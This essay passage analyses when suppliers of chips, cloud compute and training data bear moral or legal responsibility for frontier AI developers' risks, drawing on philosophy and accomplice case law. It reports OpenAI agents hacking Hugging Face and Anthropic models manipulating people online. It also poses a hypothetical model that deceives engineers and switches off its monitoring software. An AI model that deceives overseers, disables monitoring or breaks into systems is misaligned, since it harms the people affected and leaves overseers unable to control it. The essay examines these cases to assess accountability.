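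The table leaves out the harm refusal would do. Suppose the same withdrawal would delay medical advances by three months, and those advances would save two million lives a year. If no rival replaced the supply, 500,000 lives would be lost. Refusal would still be clearly worth it if *p* were 10 percent, but at 1 percent the gain and the loss would be equal. Replaceability doesn't affect this comparison, because rivals who replace nine tenths of the supply also remove about nine tenths of the delay. The gain and the loss to the rest of the world both shrink, and which is larger still depends on *p* and the value of the benefits. The supplier's lost revenue does not shrink in the same way, which may explain why companies find the replaceability argument so persuasive.

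Refusal can still raise the risk if it puts a less careful developer in the lead. Suppose the risk is 10 percent with a careful developer in front and 12 percent with a careless one. With *r* at 0.9, refusal lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points. A 2.5 percent chance that it also puts the careless developer in front would cancel that gain (2.5 percent of 2 points is 0.05). A supplier to the careful developer therefore has a much better reason to stay than a supplier to the careless one, whose refusal might put the careful developer in front and lower the risk further.

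All of this measures what a refusal would achieve, which is a different thing from how much blame a supplier bears.

### What could suppliers know by late 2026?

A supplier that asked in 2020 whether its customers were endangering the public could have found little evidence. But in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control AI systems. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing the work. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so a supplier could not dismiss the statement as a complaint from junior staff.

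Joe Benton then left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August, citing incidents in which hundreds of OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models had manipulated people on the internet. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, resigned over the danger of human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention in the days after his post. Unlike in earlier cases, important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. In early October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and wrote that AI labs should run like nuclear plants, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

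*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the leaders of the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on Saturday 12 September. Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which models improve.

Nvidia's chief executive publicly disagreed with his own customers, telling CBS that people who spread fear about the technology they were building "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that he suggested alarm about AI-driven cyberattacks was also a sales pitch. He also suspected that developers wanted relief from existing law. The plaintiffs in an antitrust suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are also suspicious and call the slowdown agreement self-serving, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut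 down* (2026).

A supplier can say that it heard the warnings and reasonably disbelieved them. This defence has some merit. A company that says its product could wreck the internet is also saying that its product is powerful, and a developer that truly feared its next model could stop ordering the chips to train it. But a chip seller has at least as clear a motive to disbelieve the warnings, since it earns more when its customers hurry. Suspecting either side's motives doesn't change the evidence. The people who resigned gave up well-paid jobs, which makes their warnings hard to read as a sales pitch, though some took new work that depends on concern about AI. Benton, for example, was about to join METR, which evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are.

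Huang also does not deny the most important evidence. He told Klein that the Hugging Face break-in had revealed two engineering problems, containment and alignment. TechSpot reports that Nvidia now owns Hugging Face, so Nvidia presumably has better access to the facts than almost any other supplier.

Huang also accepts the moral principle. If labs say there is no way to contain their experiments, he argued, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down", because the damage to humanity would be too great. A little earlier, he had said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). His disagreement with Amodei is therefore about how bad things are. Amodei asks for time to make AI safer but does not say that nobody can control it, so Huang's condition for shutting down the labs has not been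 met. But someone who holds Huang's view has a reason to find out whether labs can contain their experiments, and a supplier can ask its customers directly.

Huang would probably answer that this is the developers' business. He said that "these are companies with agency" and that they can decline to launch an unsafe product. That is true, and the main responsibility is theirs, but Nvidia also has agency and can decline an order.

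By September, a large supplier could no longer easily excuse itself by saying it didn't know about the risk. It could still be excused for not believing the risk was real, if it had looked into the matter and had reasons it could defend. A small caterer, or a labelling firm that never learns its customer's name, could still plead ignorance.

### Does Bengio's appeal reach suppliers?

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who made modern AI possible, published an open letter to people who work on AI, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it conflicts with their aim of shipping the next model. He admits that he once believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. He says he does not judge those who stay, but asks them to consider whether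 they want to be part of the effort and invites them to join groups such as LawZero, his own non-profit.

Two of his reasons apply at least as strongly to suppliers. Under its contract, a supplier has less chance than a safety researcher to make a model safer from within, and the temptation to believe what is convenient surely grows with the size of the contract.

His positive proposal is harder to apply to suppliers. A researcher who moves to LawZero takes scarce skills to a place that lacks them. A chip maker that turned away every frontier developer would still have to sell its chips to somebody, and it would have far more than LawZero could use. It could set some aside for independent safety research, but that is a much smaller step than leaving. Withdrawing would also hurt people who never had a choice, such as employees and unrelated customers.

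The appeal seems to apply more easily to individuals who work at suppliers than to the suppliers themselves. An engineer who designs training clusters at a cloud provider faces almost the same choice as an engineer at OpenAI. But with both versions of the appeal, if only the safety-minded leave, the developer keeps the staff and suppliers who worry least.

Bengio also writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". This is too strict a guide for suppliers. Taken literally, it would rule out LawZero's own work unless that work carried no risk, and a supplier couldn't use it to tell a careful customer from a reckless one.

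### Many hands

A supplier's employees may never raise the question, because none of them thinks it is their job to ask. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a version of this among government officials in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), and called it the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a decision that it becomes hard to say who is responsible for the result.

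Suppliers may also be unable to see the risks they contribute to. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, 2023) describes an "accountability horizon", the point in a chain beyond which a company can no longer see who is involved or what they do. A cloud provider may know its customer well but know nothing about that customer's own customers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adds that some risks arise only when parts from different companies interact, so each company can examine its own work and find nothing wrong. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while keeping the business that uses the AI primarily responsible. Microsoft funded the research, though such a rule would, if anything, bring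 companies like Microsoft under more regulation. The paper's supply chain starts with the developer, but the same four criteria would also work for the developer's suppliers, and would assign more responsibility to a cloud provider than to the maker of its cooling pumps.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Widder and Dawn Nafus, an anthropologist at Intel, interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects. The engineers often felt that the questions in guidelines for responsible AI, such as how a system might do harm, were outside their power, competence or job. Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that people can make and use separately. Modularity is good engineering because the maker of one part doesn't have to understand the rest, but it also encourages people to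 think that harm is the responsibility of whoever comes before or after them in the chain.

Twenty-seven interviews can't establish how common this attitude is, and the study came before the incidents of 2026. The interviews are evidence of what engineers feel responsible for, but their actual responsibility may be greater. Kutz's Miriam reasoned in the same way when she said that she only worked in the lab. If the attitude is at all common among suppliers, a company can hold every piece of knowledge that premise 4 requires without any one employee putting the pieces together. Following the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, Widder and Nafus suggest that people start from their own position and take responsibility for their relations with those next to them, rather than try to foresee everything. For a cloud engineer, that might mean asking the customer's engineers how they contain a model during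 testing.

### Duties without guilt

Premise 2 may fail even if the race as a whole is indefensible. Each developer might be justified in continuing, because stopping alone would only change which developer leads. Suppliers would then have no single principal to be complicit with, although everyone in the chain would be helping to keep a dangerous race going.

The philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about situations like this in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006). Her main example was the clothing trade, in which workers are treated badly even though shoppers, retailers and factory owners mostly follow accepted rules. She contrasted the liability model of responsibility, in which people are blamed for harm they have already caused, with her own forward-looking social connection model. Under her model, people who take part in a process that produces injustice share a responsibility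 to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy, and they can usually meet that responsibility only by acting with others.

Young argued that how much a person should do depends on four things: their power over the process, how far they benefit from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to act together with others. Nvidia and the large cloud providers score highly on power and benefit, while a caterer scores low on both. Suppliers' interest in change is less obvious, but Young pointed out that those with the most power often have an interest in keeping things as they are, so pressure may have to come from elsewhere. Acting together carries a legal risk, since suppliers that jointly refused to sell could expect an antitrust suit like the one against the developers.

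Her theory has to be extended somewhat to cover AI. She was writing about existing injustices, whose victims could speak for themselves, whereas the victims of an AI catastrophe are so far hypothetical. But the structure is similar, and her account has a practical advantage over the argument from complicity, because a supplier can act without first admitting that its customer is a wrongdoer or settling whether the risk is 1 percent or 10. It can support outside audits, which Huang favours, or ask for evidence of containment in its next contract, because it is well placed to do so.

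Martha Nussbaum thought Young was too lenient. In her foreword to Young's posthumous *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she argued that people who neglect a forward-looking duty can, as time passes, be blamed for failing in it. If Nussbaum is right, a supplier that was blameless when its customers called for a slowdown in September 2026 will not stay blameless if it does nothing.

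## When does the law treat a supplier as an accomplice?

No court will convict a supplier for neglecting the shared, forward-looking responsibility that Young described. Accomplice law covers much less. Lawyers call it aiding and abetting, and in most legal systems it has three elements:

1. The principal commits an offence or a civil wrong.
2. The supplier substantially assists that offence or wrong.
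3. The supplier has the required state of mind when it helps.

In civil cases, US judges usually start from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Linda Hamilton lived with a burglar, Bernard Welch, and handled the accounts and correspondence for selling what he stole. Welch killed a householder who surprised him, while Hamilton was elsewhere and knew nothing about it. The court still made her pay damages for the death, because she had knowingly helped his criminal business for years and violence was a foreseeable result. An accomplice can therefore owe damages for harm she never expected, if she knew about the wrongdoing that led to it.

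### Knowing about a crime and wanting it

Suppliers want to be paid and rarely want their customers to commit crimes. Most cases against them therefore depend on whether the law requires a helper to act with the purpose of bringing the crime about, or only to know about it. A seller who knows exactly what the customer is planning may go free under the first test but is guilty under the second, where the trial is mostly about what the seller knew.

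English criminal law comes close to treating a supplier as an accomplice whenever he knows that the buyer will use the goods to commit a crime. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge operator at a colliery told a lorry driver that his load was over the legal limit. The driver said he would risk it, and the operator gave him the ticket that completed the sale. The court upheld the Coal Board's conviction for aiding and abetting the driving offence, though the Board had no interest in putting an overloaded lorry on the road. One of the judges, Patrick Devlin, reasoned that a man who sells a gun for use in a murder can be an accomplice even if he cares only about the price.

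The UK Supreme Court tightened the rule in *R v Jogee* (2016). An accomplice must now intend to assist the crime, and foreseeing the crime is only evidence of that intention. But the judges added that an arms supplier might intend to help without positively intending that any particular offence be committed, so Devlin's gun seller is probably still guilty. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a seller can be guilty of assisting an offence that never takes place, if he believed it would happen and acted unreasonably.

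English civil law is more lenient towards sellers, because the claimant has to show that buyer and seller shared a common design. When record companies sued Amstrad in the 1980s for selling a twin-deck cassette recorder, it was common knowledge that many buyers would copy music illegally. Amstrad won because the buyers alone decided what to copy.

US federal criminal law tends to require that an accomplice act with the purpose of furthering the crime. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), Peoni sold forged banknotes to a man who resold them to a second man, and the prosecution argued that Peoni was an accomplice to the second man's possession of them. Judge Learned Hand disagreed, holding that an accomplice must take part in the crime as something he wishes to bring about. Peoni surely knew that the notes would be passed on, but once he had his money, it made no difference to him who ended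 up with them.

The US Supreme Court later blurred the line between knowledge and intent somewhat. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), which arose from a drug deal where someone fired a gun, it held that a person who actively joins a crime with full knowledge of it has the necessary intent, as long as he learned the facts early enough to walk away. It expressly left open whether a supplier such as a gun-shop owner has that intent if he knows what a customer is planning and doesn't care.

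Courts can also infer purpose from how a supplier does business. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a drug wholesaler's conviction for conspiracy. The company had been mailing a country doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, when an average doctor needed about 400 smaller ones a year. A few years earlier, the Court had cleared merchants who sold sugar and cans to illegal distillers. It distinguished the two cases partly because morphine was dangerous and restricted, which made a huge order more suspicious than a huge order of sugar. Advanced chips are restricted like morphine, in their case for export, but an enormous order from a frontier developer is normal business.

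Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires that the helper act "for the purpose of facilitating the commission" of the crime. The earlier tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda had generally required only that the helper know his acts would assist the crime. Lawyers disagree about how much the change narrows the rule, since a person can intend to help without wanting the result. The court tries only individuals, for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. It could hardly prosecute a cloud provider's executives unless somebody used a model in one of those crimes.

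A supplier can't escape a knowledge test by taking care not to find out. US courts treat a person as knowing a fact if he believes it is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it, and English courts have a similar rule. Mere carelessness about the facts is not enough for either. (Export law defines knowledge more broadly.)

### Poison gas, chemicals and cement

Bruno Tesch's firm in Hamburg sold Zyklon B, a prussic acid gas, for killing lice and other vermin. The SS bought the gas and used it to murder people at Auschwitz and elsewhere. A British military court tried Tesch and two colleagues in March 1946. According to *The Zyklon B Case*, the law report of the trial, the firm was the exclusive agent for the region east of the Elbe, and the manufacturer shipped the gas directly to customers.

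The judge advocate, the court's legal adviser, told its members that they had to be sure of three facts: the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, Tesch's firm had supplied it, and the accused knew what it was for. He did not ask them to find that Tesch wanted anyone to die. Tesch's lawyer argued that selling a product with legitimate uses could not be a war crime. That would have been a good defence for a seller who knew only of those uses, but a former stenographer testified that Tesch had told her in 1942 that the gas was being used on people, and a former bookkeeper described a report in which Tesch offered to train SS men in the method.

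The prosecution had no such direct evidence against Karl Weinbacher, the second-in-command, and relied on his position. He ran the firm whenever Tesch travelled, for up to 200 days a year, took a commission on profits, and had access to books that listed Auschwitz as the second-largest customer. His lawyer replied that killing people takes far less gas than killing insects, so the orders would not have looked odd. The court convicted him. Judging by the report, the case against him looks weak, and his conviction suggests that a court may infer a great deal from a manager's seniority when the crime is terrible enough.

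The third defendant, Joachim Drosihn, was a technician. The judge advocate advised that if Drosihn could neither influence the supply nor prevent it, he was not guilty, whatever he knew. The court acquitted him. By the same reasoning, an engineer at a chip company with no say over sales would face little risk of liability as an accomplice, whatever he might conclude about his job from Bengio's letter. Tesch's lawyer asked for a lighter sentence, arguing that the SS would have managed without Tesch. The plea failed, and the British executed both Tesch and Weinbacher.

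Forty years later Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq more than 1,100 tons of thiodiglycol, which its government made into mustard gas. Iraqi forces used the gas against Iranians and against Kurdish civilians. In a 2007 judgment quoted in the European Court of Human Rights decision *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), the appeal court in The Hague accepted that van Anraat had acted only for profit. It still held him to be an accomplice, because Dutch law defines an accomplice as someone who deliberately provides the means for an offence, and he had consciously done so. The appeal court raised his sentence from 15 years to 17, and the Dutch Supreme Court then cut it by six months because of the long wait, as JURIST reported in *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009).

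Van Anraat also argued that he was replaceable. The presiding judge at his first trial told him that he could not answer by saying the attacks would have happened without him, according to Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq*. The argument was also factually weak, because other suppliers had pulled out by 1984, and the appeal court found that from 1985 Iraq depended on him completely for the chemical. His centrality on Lepora and Goodin's measure was close to 1, so the case is weak evidence of how a court would treat one of ten interchangeable sellers.

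The Dutch courts acquitted van Anraat of complicity in genocide, but accounts of the trial court's reasons differ. The European Court of Human Rights attributes the acquittal to a lack of proof of genocidal intent. The International Crimes Database, in *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, attributes it to a lack of proof that he knew Iraq would use the chemical to destroy the Kurdish population. On either account, a supplier can have the state of mind required for one crime but not for a graver one that the customer commits with the same goods, so knowing that a customer is generally dangerous isn't enough.

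In the most recent case, the French cement company Lafarge kept a plant running in northern Syria during the civil war by paying armed groups, including Islamic State. *16e chambre correctionnelle* (2026), the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris's statement on its judgment of 13 April 2026, puts the payments at €5,593,897. The money bought safe passage for staff and lorries, as well as raw materials from suppliers the groups controlled. The court convicted the company and eight individuals of financing terrorism. It found that they obviously did not share the groups' ideology, but that they knew where the money was going and that this knowledge was enough for a conviction. It sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison.

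Lafarge's side claimed that the groups had extorted the money. The judges replied that the company had been free to close the plant and had gained from the arrangement, even fending off Turkish competitors, according to *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026). The judgment is not final. All the defendants appealed on 28 April, according to the law firm Gide's *Jugement Lafarge* (2026). On 26 May, the Cour d'appel de Paris announced in *Demandes de mise en liberté dans le dossier de financement du terrorisme* (2026) that it had released Lafont and his former deputy under supervision until the new trial.

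Financing terrorism is a separate offence, though, and the payer is the principal offender. Gide points out that prosecutors need not prove that any terrorist act followed or that the payer wanted one. The court did require knowledge of where the money went, so Gide goes too far in complaining that this reduces the mental element to nothing. Lafarge is still under separate investigation for complicity in crimes against humanity. According to Eurojust's *National Jurisprudence summary*, France's highest court ruled in that investigation in 2021 that knowingly paying millions of dollars to an organisation with a purely criminal purpose can amount to complicity, and that a commercial aim is only a motive. The ruling is less alarming for AI suppliers than it first sounds, because no frontier developer has a purely criminal purpose.

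### Suing an accomplice in the United States

Suing a supplier in US civil courts has become harder. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man who died in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. A federal terrorism statute expressly allows suits against anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to such an attack, and the companies knew that Islamic State used their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group the same service as everybody else, had given it no special help with the attack, and had no general duty to remove it from their platforms. The Court treated knowledge and assistance as a sliding scale, so a supplier whose help was remote is liable only if it had a more culpable state of mind.

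The Court said a company might still be liable if it provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells a terrorist group something especially dangerous, and it cited the morphine wholesaler's case. A cloud provider that rents out machines at a list price is in much the same position as Twitter, but the comparison is weaker for one that designs a cluster for a single developer and keeps engineers on call for it.

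Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Supreme Court, again unanimous, rejected Mexico's suit against US gun makers. A federal statute shields gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their guns, but not if the maker knowingly helped a dealer break the law. Mexico alleged that the makers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers for the drug cartels. The Court held that this was indifference at most. Mexico had identified no particular illegal sale that the makers helped with, and the makers sold mainly through distributors, who also supplied law-abiding dealers. The makers did not become accomplices by failing to police the dealers. Nvidia, which sells many of its chips through server makers, could make nearly all of the same arguments.

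Both of those cases were about whether the supplier had done enough to count as an accomplice. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide that question in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), its ruling of 23 June 2026. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government persecutes, alleged that Cisco had built a surveillance system for finding them. According to their complaint, Chinese engineers could not build such a system themselves, and Cisco's own marketing promised that it would serve the campaign against Falun Gong. If the allegations are true, Cisco helped the Chinese government far more than Twitter helped Islamic State.

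The plaintiffs relied on two statutes. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue in US courts over violations of international law, but it doesn't specify which violations. In 2004 the Supreme Court had left judges limited discretion to recognise new claims. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, removed that discretion. She held that creating a right to sue is a job for Congress, particularly where foreign policy is involved, and that if courts can't create a claim for the underlying violation, nobody can be liable under the statute for aiding and abetting it. The second statute, the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, allows suits against anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. Barrett read that word as requiring a closer causal link than accomplices have, and noted that the Act never mentions aiding and abetting.

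The Court voted 6–3 on the Alien Tort Statute and 8–1 on the torture statute, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims* (2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented on both. Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined her on the Alien Tort Statute but agreed with the majority's result on the torture statute. Sotomayor objected that the majority had overruled the 2004 decision without admitting it. She would have let judges weigh foreign policy case by case, and she thought this case was easy because Congress and several administrations had already condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong. On the torture statute, she argued that, in ordinary English, a company that equips a torture chamber subjects people to torture.

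Her reading of "subjects" seems at least as natural as Barrett's, but suppliers can now rely on the majority's rule. A foreigner whom a government persecutes with an American company's AI system can no longer sue the company or its suppliers under the Alien Tort Statute. But the majority left alone three claims that date from the eighteenth century (piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors). It also left open the possibility of suing a person who orders torture. Plaintiffs can still sue under statutes in which Congress expressly provided for aiding and abetting liability, such as the terrorism statute in *Taamneh*. The ruling doesn't affect criminal prosecutions, claims under state tort law, or cases in foreign courts.

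### What could a developer do that a supplier would be helping with?

A prosecutor who wanted to treat an AI supplier as an accomplice would first have to identify an offence by the developer. The most direct candidates are breaches of the new state AI laws. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar and is due to take effect in January 2027. These laws may not last, because President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice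 Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines available from August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The duty to mitigate comes closer than anything else in these laws to making a dangerous level of risk a wrong in itself. None of these laws forbids training a model merely because it is large or because its developers fear it.

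Breaking these rules usually leads to a civil penalty or an administrative fine. Criminal accomplice law generally requires a crime, so it would not apply, and SB 53 has no penalty for those who help a developer. Federal judges would probably interpret that omission as Barrett did. California judges interpret their own state's statutes and might disagree, but holding a supplier liable under SB 53 this way would be new.

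Older laws may matter more. Anthropic has registered to sell shares to the public, and a developer that hid a serious incident while doing so could be committing securities fraud. Under a 1994 decision that Barrett relied on in *Cisco*, private investors can't sue those who helped. The US securities regulator can, and it need only prove that they acted knowingly or recklessly.

It is harder to treat a supplier as an accomplice to the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in would have been a crime if an OpenAI employee had done it, but hacking offences generally require a person who intends the intrusion, and according to public accounts nobody at OpenAI did. Hugging Face may have a good claim that OpenAI was negligent, but US courts disagree about whether anyone can aid and abet negligence. A plaintiff would do better to argue that the supplier itself was negligent. The suits against Google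 and Microsoft over deaths linked to chatbots raise the same sort of question.

### A hidden incident

In a hypothetical case, a large Californian developer is training a model on 3 March when, outside any test, the model deceives the engineers and switches off the software that monitors it. The safety team concludes that the event materially raises the risk of catastrophe, so SB 53 requires the developer to report it by 18 March. Its executives decide not to, and on 20 March they publish a safety report claiming that the monitoring has never failed. On 25 March an engineer at the cloud provider finds traces of the event in the logs. A manager at the developer tells her what happened and says that nobody is going to report it. The cloud provider's contract with the developer is up for renewal on 31 March.

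The developer has broken the law at least twice, and the provider now knows it. Even if a court were willing to apply accomplice law to SB 53, the second element would be missing. The provider's obvious contribution is compute, which helped to train the model, but the training was lawful and SB 53 does not require a developer to stop after an incident. Renting out machines also did nothing to hide the event from the state. The earlier developer that skipped its tests was different because the law in that case forbade the training itself, so every hour on the machines helped to break it.

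If the provider renews on 31 March, it chooses to continue with full knowledge and while it can still walk away, as *Rosemond* requires. A prosecutor could show a jury the contract's date as evidence of that choice. But renewal strengthens only the evidence of the provider's state of mind. It also helps with the concealment if the new terms serve that purpose, for instance by having the provider wipe its logs every week or move the work to an account under another name.

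Suppose the contract was renewed on 1 March and the engineer still makes her discovery on the 25th. Signing was innocent, because a helper must have the guilty state of mind when he helps. The provider is also bound to perform the contract. If it continues the same service and says nothing, its conduct resembles Twitter's, and SB 53 doesn't require a cloud provider to report its customer. The provider is in a weaker position if the contract lets it suspend a customer that breaks the law. Liability arose in *Gamble* because the weighbridge operator could still have withheld the ticket.

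In both versions, the provider's position changes if the developer asks it to delete the logs and it agrees. It is then directly helping with the concealment, no matter when the contract was signed. Under a knowledge test, the provider would have little defence. Under a purpose test, it could say that it was merely obliging a customer, but this would be hard to believe if it also owned shares in the developer, since their value might depend on the secret being kept. A court can more easily find purpose as well as knowledge when a supplier has invested in its customer, as Amazon and Microsoft have done.

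Suppose, finally, that the developer reports the incident on time, satisfies every regulator and keeps training. Its safety staff have warned in a memo that the next model may be uncontrollable, and the provider has read it. The provider isn't an accomplice, even though it knows about the danger and its machines are indispensable, because lawful development is not an offence, however risky. More evidence of what the provider knew would make no difference. A legislature could change that by forbidding training under defined conditions, or by making some kinds of supply offences in themselves, as France did with terrorist financing.

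## When must a supplier pay for harm done by a customer's AI model?

A supplier can owe damages even if it was not complicit in a customer's wrongdoing. Victims can sue under tort law, the part of civil law that compensates people for injuries, and can win without proving that the supplier knew about the wrongdoing or wanted it to happen. The law firm K&L Gates, in its client alert *AI Product Liability* (2026), expects product liability to be the main legal theory in the next wave of AI lawsuits. Suppliers can also be sued for negligence.

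### Bad parts, bad buyers and ordinary carelessness

Under the American component-parts rule, a company that makes a part for someone else's product is liable for harm done by the finished product in only two situations. Either the part was defective and the defect caused the harm, or the company was substantially involved in integrating the part into the product's design and the integration made the product defective.

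If a chip miscalculated and caused a hospital's model to recommend the wrong dose, the chip would be a defective part. But as far as anyone knows, the chips involved in the Hugging Face break-in worked correctly, so Hugging Face would have to show that the chip maker helped design whatever went wrong. Nvidia's engineers help large customers tune their software, but making a model train faster is weak evidence that they helped design how it behaves.

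Claims over rented compute face an earlier obstacle, because product liability covers products and a cloud provider sells a service. Claims over labelled data face a similar one, because US courts seldom treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart much like a compass. Training examples seem closer to the chart, since nobody reads them for their ideas. If judges agree, labelling firms may be more exposed to liability than chip makers, because their examples directly shape what a model does. The firms would reply that they followed the developer's specification, which usually protects a parts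 maker unless the specification was obviously dangerous.

Under the rule of negligent entrustment, a person who hands something over is liable if he knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient is likely to use it dangerously. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court held that a shop could be liable for selling a rifle to a drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend. In *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), Connecticut's Supreme Court rejected the same theory against the maker of the rifle used in the Sandy Hook school shooting, because the families hadn't shown that the maker had reason to distrust its own direct buyer. Nvidia could make the same argument whenever it sells through a server maker. A cloud provider deals with the developer directly and can take its machines back, so it would find it harder to defend leaving them with a customer whose models kept escaping. But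 courts developed the rule in cases about cars and guns, and they would have to extend it to cover remote access to a server, and extend it further to cover a dataset.

A supplier is liable for ordinary negligence only if it owed the victim a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused the harm. The harm must also have been foreseeable, and since July 2026 it has been hard for a cloud provider to claim that a model's escape from testing is unforeseeable. But foreseeability alone doesn't make the supplier liable, because US law rarely obliges anyone to control what another party does.

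A later act by someone else can also break the chain of causation, unless the risk of that act is what made the supplier's conduct careless. Suppose a cloud provider misconfigures a network and a model escapes through the gap. Proper settings were meant to prevent such an escape, so the provider can't blame it on someone else. If the settings were sound and the developer ran a reckless test, the provider has a good defence. A chip maker would nearly always have this defence, but a labelling firm might not if it had carelessly included dangerous examples in its data. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system acted autonomously, but it is unclear whether a company that only supplied the developer did any of these things.

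Even a careless supplier may not have to pay for the largest losses. US courts seldom award negligence damages for financial losses unless the claimant also suffered injury or property damage. After the Aliso Canyon gas leak of 2015, California's Supreme Court ruled that local businesses that had lost only income could not recover damages for negligence. Much of the damage from Amodei's imagined botnet would also be purely financial.

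### What Google was accused of

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided which of Garcia's claims could go ahead. At that stage, the judge had to assume the allegations were true.

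Garcia alleged that Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, the founders of Character Technologies, had developed a chatbot model called LaMDA while working at Google. Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety policies, but encouraged them to continue developing the technology. They left that November to start the company. According to the complaint, Google staff had first built the company's model. In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with specialised chips through its cloud in return for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024, after Sewell's death, Google licensed the model and rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal.

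Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The surviving claims against Google included component-part liability, aiding and abetting, negligence, failure to warn, unfair trade practices and unjust enrichment.

Conway wrote that the component claim would have failed if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had made public. It survived because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own intellectual property and AI technology to the app. Conway cited the cloud contract as evidence that Google took a substantial part in integrating them, since the complaint said Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips.

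This seems the weakest step in her reasoning. A supplier can provide something indispensable, such as electricity, without having any say in the design. Conway cited a case in which a company designed car seats jointly with the car maker Saturn, yet the court found that the company played no substantial part in integrating them. Google's history with the model would have better supported the same result.

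The history mattered more to the aiding and abetting claim, which requires actual knowledge. Conway inferred that knowledge from Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers. She also distinguished Google's cloud service from what Twitter gave Islamic State, because Google had tailored its service to one customer's needs. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that Google may have believed the early problems had been dealt with, and that evidence of this could have changed the result later.

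Conway treated the defendants as a group in her negligence analysis. She held that they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app, and that they were in a position to control that risk. Google hadn't released the app, and she gave no separate reason to think that Google controlled the risk.

A Google spokesperson told Law360 that the company had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called it historic that Google could be liable for supplying digital infrastructure. He reads too much into the ruling. Without LaMDA, Google's only contribution in the case would have been a tailored cloud contract, with no internal research from which to infer knowledge, and Conway didn't say that such a contract would be enough.

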